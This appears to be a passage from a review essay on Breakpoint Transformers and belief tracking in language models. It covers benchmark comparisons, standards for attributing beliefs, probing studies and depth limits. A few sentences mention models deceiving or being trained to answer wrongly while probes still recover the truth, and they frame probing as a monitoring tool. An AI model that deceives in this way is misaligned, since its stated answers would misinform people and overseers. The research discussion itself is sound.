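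*Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) presented a model called CGLI in August 2022, four months before the conference. CGLI scored 94.1%, 77.3% and 28.0% on TRIP's three tiers. The breakpoint paper claims the best results to date on TRIP, but its model beat CGLI only on the third tier.

Ma and colleagues also explain why the RoBERTa system did so badly on the second tier. It judged separately for each sentence whether that sentence was part of a conflict. In 47.6% of test examples it flagged more or fewer than two sentences, and so automatically scored zero. It also encoded each sentence without the rest of the story. Much of the breakpoint model's 34.7-point gain may therefore come from avoiding these design faults rather than from tracking beliefs.

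CGLI encodes the full story again for every person or object at every sentence, which comes to about 40 passes for a typical TRIP story. The breakpoint model got a better third-tier score with one pass for all its breakpoints and fewer parameters (220 million, compared with about 360 million for CGLI).

A year later, Zhang, Storks and colleagues (2023), in *From Heuristic to Analytic*, raised the third-tier score to 41.1% by changing the order of the steps. Their model, built on CGLI, first chooses the impossible story and deletes the other. It then picks the two conflicting sentences, deletes the rest, and predicts physical states only for what remains. A version without the deletions reached 33.8%, so the order accounts for about seven points. The model can't undo a wrong early choice, because it has already deleted the text needed to correct it.

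| | Plausible story | + conflicting sentences | + physical states | Third tier as share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (Storks and colleagues) | 72.9 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 48 |
| CGLI (Ma and colleagues) | 94.1 | 77.3 | 28.0 | 36 |
| Breakpoint model | 80.6 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 60 |
| Heuristic-analytic (Zhang and colleagues) | 94.3 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 55 |

All figures are percentages. The last column shows how often a model that had found the conflict also gave the right states for it. The breakpoint model scores highest here, and its verdicts handle the physical-state part of TRIP. The comparison favors it somewhat, because CGLI found many more conflicts and some of the extra ones were probably harder to explain. Even so, the column suggests that the breakpoint model's main weakness on TRIP was finding the conflict, a task it left to the decoder.

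Zhang and colleagues also tried general language models, giving them instructions and four worked examples instead of training them. When they asked InstructGPT for each tier separately, it scored 7.1% on the third tier. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 10.8%, and asking for the story first, then the sentences, then the states raised it to 23.9%. This was still below the score of the breakpoint model, which is far smaller but was trained on the task.

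Researchers have since applied the three tiers to other languages. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) tested four models, including two versions of Llama 3.1, and again found that the physical states were the hardest part. The models did better when the impossible story contained a replaced sentence than when two sentences were swapped. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) extends the approach to Basque.

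*World Models in Words* (2026) found a similar result with images. It examined the written reasoning of seven models that answer questions about physical changes in pictures. Between 18% and 42% of their correct answers came with physically invalid reasoning, and for GPT-4o the share was above 30%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

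## Judging whether the answers are the model's beliefs

Breakpoint Transformers defines a belief as simply a truth value given to a proposition at some point in a story, so every verdict the model gives counts as a belief. In everyday use, the word also implies a link to behaviour. Someone who believes her keys are in the drawer will open it when she needs them. Richardson and colleagues concede that their model's verdicts may lack this link. They say that the causal relation between the information at the breakpoints and the model's output is unclear, and that the model may give answers that contradict its own breakpoint beliefs.

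The model's design explains why. The added layer and the classifier compute the verdict on "Mary has the apple" from the vector at a marker. T5's decoder produces the answer to "Where is the apple?" and can use the vectors of all the words in its input. It could therefore get "kitchen" from the vectors for "apple" and "kitchen" without using any [B] marker.

The separation goes further in TRIP. The model chooses the plausible story from an input that contains both stories, but it finds the conflicting sentences and labels the physical states from another input, which contains one story with numbered sentences. The vectors used to label the physical states are therefore not used to choose the story, even though the labels are supposed to explain that choice.

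### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for when it is useful to call a state inside a language model a belief. The standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers can infer people's beliefs from the bets they choose, but a language model can't collect winnings, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking at the model's internal vectors instead.

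Accuracy means that the beliefs someone reads out of the model are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer. It is a requirement because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. The breakpoint model is accurate on stories of familiar length but much less accurate on longer ones.

Accuracy can also mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that separated true statements from false ones with more than 80% accuracy on common facts. The original statements were all affirmative, like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added statements with "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had probably detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original set. The example propositions in *Breakpoint Transformers* are also all affirmative, and the paper reports no test on sentences like "John does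 not have the apple".

For coherence, the beliefs should be consistent, including across different wordings of the same fact, and the method should also work on combinations such as "John is in the kitchen and Mary has the apple". The CLUTRR constraints test some of this, since inverse family relations are two wordings of the same fact, like Herrmann and Levinstein's example of a cup to the right of a dog and a dog to the left of a cup. On longer stories, the model almost always broke at least one constraint. Richardson and colleagues report no results for combined propositions.

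Herrmann and Levinstein deal with beliefs held at a single time and leave open how a model's beliefs at different times should fit together. The test in Breakpoint Transformers is stricter in this respect, because many CLUTRR constraints connect different breakpoints, as in the story of Lisa, Derrick and Qiana.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects. The breakpoint model is uniform by design within one story set, because a single classifier handles every proposition at every marker. But Richardson and colleagues trained a separate model for each set, using the larger T5 for CLUTRR and the smaller one for bAbI and TRIP. Nobody knows whether the classifier that reads "John has the apple" from a bAbI marker could read "the telephone has power" from a TRIP marker. Training one model on two of the sets and testing it on the third would be a first test of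 this.

The caveat in Breakpoint Transformers concerns use, the standard that a belief should help determine what the model outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this by changing the supposed belief and watching the model's behaviour. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, a researcher could push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether it now recommends holding up a newspaper. They warn that such tests are hard to interpret in general, because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, a model trying to deceive someone would also benefit from true beliefs, but would say something different from an honest one. This is much less of a problem in bAbI, where the model's only job is to give the one correct answer.

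### Moving the apple back to John

An experiment to test whether the model uses the information at a breakpoint would need a slightly different story, because in the original the apple is in the kitchen whoever holds it. Suppose John and Mary are in the kitchen [B]1, John picks up an apple [B]2, he gives it to Mary [B]3, and Mary goes to the garden [B]4. The answer to "Where is the apple?" is now "garden", but it would be "kitchen" if John had kept the apple.

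The experimenter would change the vectors at [B]3 and [B]4 until the classifier labels "John has the apple" true and "Mary has the apple" false, and then let the decoder answer. The classifier's score is bᵀMc + a, so the score for "true" rises fastest when the breakpoint vector b moves in the direction Mc. But the decoder works from the encoder's vectors, so changing b would affect only the classifier's label. The experimenter would have to trace the change back through the added layer and the projection, and then change the encoder's vector at each marker during the same pass that produces the answer.

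If the answer changes to "kitchen", the decoder relies on the markers. If it stays "garden" while the verdict is that John has the apple, the decoder gets its answer from somewhere else. The test would need two controls: a random change of the same size should leave the answer alone, and "Where is Mary?" should still get "garden". A negative result would apply only to the markers, because the model might track the apple in the vectors of ordinary words. In 2021, Li and colleagues changed a model's continuations by swapping such vectors.

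An easier test, which needs no intervention, is to count how often the model's answer matches its belief at the last breakpoint. The bAbI model trained on both tasks labelled 98.5% of propositions correctly but answered only 94.9% of questions correctly. Some of its wrong answers therefore probably contradict correct beliefs, unless its mistaken labels fall mainly on the facts that the questions are about. The count would settle this, but Richardson and colleagues don't report it.

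### The case for the authors

Richardson and colleagues want beliefs that are faithful to the end task, meaning that they reflect how the model performs it. To achieve this, they train one encoder for both belief tracking and the end task. The decoder then has accurate information available at the markers, and training may teach it to use that information. This is plausible, and *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* offers some support, since including the state of the world in training improved both the model's tracking and the quality of the text it generated. In the breakpoint paper, the effect on answers was slight, sometimes positive and sometimes negative, which is weak evidence that the decoder makes much use of the markers.

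A philosophical argument also supports the authors. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Imagining is different, since someone who isn't a chef can imagine being one without making a mistake. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed when they help with prediction, even if they misrepresent the world. On this view, such a model generally has no beliefs, however accurate its internal states are. Training that rewards truth can make truth the standard for those states, and so turn them into beliefs.

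The proposition loss is a reward of this kind, because it penalizes a verdict only for being false of the story. Breakpoint verdicts are therefore better candidates for belief than whatever a probe finds in an ordinary T5. But Hofweber and colleagues also assume that the internal states have a proper causal connection to the text the model produces, and the breakpoint paper leaves unclear whether they do.

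*Breakpoint Transformers* also makes the more practical argument that a developer can compare the model's answer with its beliefs and treat a mismatch as a reason to distrust at least one of them. *Legible Failures* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary language models and facts stated in the prompt, using disagreement between a probe and the model's output to detect errors. A measure that accounted for the direction of the disagreement detected errors better than the probe's confidence alone, which was no more useful than the model's own confidence. Comparing a probe's reading with the output can therefore help even when nobody knows whether the reading shows the cause of the answer.

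### What ordinary models keep track of

In the box study, Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B gathers the contents of a box only when the last phrase makes clear which box matters. Breakpoint training would matter less if language models instead kept an account of the situation as they processed a text. Tang and colleagues also studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, using texts with instructions to add, remove or move objects.

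CodeLlama's vector for the last word contained information about which objects the text had mentioned, but that information was not sorted by box. The model seems to combine all the changes to the relevant box at once; it did not work through them one at a time in successive layers.

When a text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model marks the jar as removed, which makes the model less likely to name a jar in *any* box. The vector for the box number also contains information about which box the jar left. Erasing that information didn't bring the removed object back into the answer, but erasing the mark at the object's own word often did. Here a probe could read a fact that the model did not use, so a successful probe can't replace the experiment with the apple.

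In the original texts, each object occurs only once, so treating it as gone from everywhere always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations where this shortcut fails. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models wrongly left out the object.

| | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84 | 49 |
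| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62 | 1 |

Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures in the first situation, 73% in the second, and only 24% in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model did better in all three situations, and nearly perfectly in the third. In bAbI, too, an object can be in only one place, so the breakpoint model could use a similar shortcut and still be almost perfectly accurate there.

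*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, ICLR 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its method reads whole propositions out of Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-following version of Llama 2, without training the model for the purpose. Each passage gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, which makes six propositions. Small classifiers first find the words for names, countries, foods and jobs. The method then pairs each attribute with a person by comparing the part of the model's internal vectors that shows which words belong together. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it should recover that Greg is the nurse.

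Feng and colleagues tested whether the model uses this part of the vectors. When they swapped it between two people, the model answered questions as if the people had swapped countries. Swapping about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough to produce this effect. For simple facts like these, an ordinary language model comes close to meeting the standard of use.

The probes' score is the number of propositions that were both true and found, divided by the number that were true, found or both. Finding five of six true propositions and adding one false one gives 5/7, or 0.71. The probes scored 0.99 on simple template sentences, 0.90 on passages rewritten as short stories and 0.78 on Spanish translations. Asking the model directly gave 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78, respectively. The probes recovered all six propositions exactly in 55% of the stories, compared with 93% for direct questions.

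The probes were more useful when something interfered with the answers. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", direct questions about the stories scored 0.48, while the probes stayed at 0.90. When the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, direct questions scored zero and the probes scored 0.68.

A model must represent the truth to reliably give its opposite, so an answer that conflicts with a belief doesn't prove that the model failed to use that belief. This complicates the paper's caveat about contradictory answers. Only an intervention can show whether the model used the belief. Nobody instructed the breakpoint model to mislead, so it more likely failed to use the belief.

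The findings from the box study and the propositional probes are compatible. Feng and colleagues studied facts that never change and left facts that change to future work. They also combined information from many words themselves, whereas Tang and colleagues looked for the contents of all the boxes in one vector. Together, the results suggest ordinary models can keep usable records of facts where the text states them, without combining those records into an up-to-date summary after each event. A breakpoint vector is meant to be such a summary, so training probably has to create it.

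This may not apply to T5. The models in both studies process text from left to right, so a question that follows the story can't affect the story's vectors. T5's encoder is two-way, so a question included in the input can affect them. The breakpoint model encodes propositions separately, so they can't affect the story's vectors, but its decoder could still answer questions the way CodeLlama does, by collecting the relevant words without using the markers.

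### What a fixed number of layers can track

Sabharwal's theoretical work with William Merrill raises the possibility that there are situations no transformer can handle. In 2023 they proved that a transformer can do no more in one pass than circuits in a class called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed depth, but each gate can combine any number of inputs, for instance by taking a majority vote. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates the conditions for the result, which are that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and that the precision of the numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

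Keeping track of five cups while someone repeatedly rearranges them appears to need more. The order of the rearrangements matters, so a tracker can't just count them or look up the last one. It can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the list. The task is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe, but nobody has proved, is larger than TC⁰. If it is larger, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem for lists of every length, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) draws the same conclusion for encoders, and the breakpoint model depends on T5's encoder.

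Sabharwal has since helped build a model meant to address this limit. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of a transformer's attention layers with a version of DeltaNet, the recurrent network that had learned to track rearrangements in the code study by Siems and colleagues. The hybrid matched its transformer counterpart on a broad test of knowledge after training on 49% less text.

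The same limit on depth is unlikely to explain the breakpoint model's failures. Richardson and colleagues don't discuss the question; this is an inference from the theorem and the design of their stories. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without bound, and a related proof in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) applies only "for sufficiently large" lengths. The longest CLUTRR stories in the proposition test have eight events, and combining eight items in pairs takes three rounds. The twenty events in a bAbI story would take five. Both T5 encoders have more layers than that, 12 in the smaller model and 24 in the larger.

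Most bAbI events are also much easier to track than moving cups, because they only overwrite a value. To find John, a model only needs the last sentence that moved him. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that a single layer of an idealized form of attention can do this kind of lookup. If Mary is carrying the apple, finding it takes two lookups, one for who last received it and one for where she last went.

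CLUTRR is closer to the hard case in that the model has to combine relations in a chain, as in "the father of the wife of the brother", although the facts never change. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* compares phrases of this form to the cup problem. With only eight facts, though, the chain is still short.

A failure to generalize from shorter stories is a better explanation, because it can occur even on tasks that a transformer can represent. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, transformers trained on up to 256 assignments made errors on longer sequences even when no variable changed its value. One version failed as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length, and another worked up to about ten times that length. The breakpoint model was trained on CLUTRR stories of up to five events, and its accuracy dropped on stories of six to eight. Training it on eight-event stories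 would help separate the two explanations. If its accuracy on them then rose close to the 95.7% it reached at the lengths it had trained on, the number of layers was not the obstacle.
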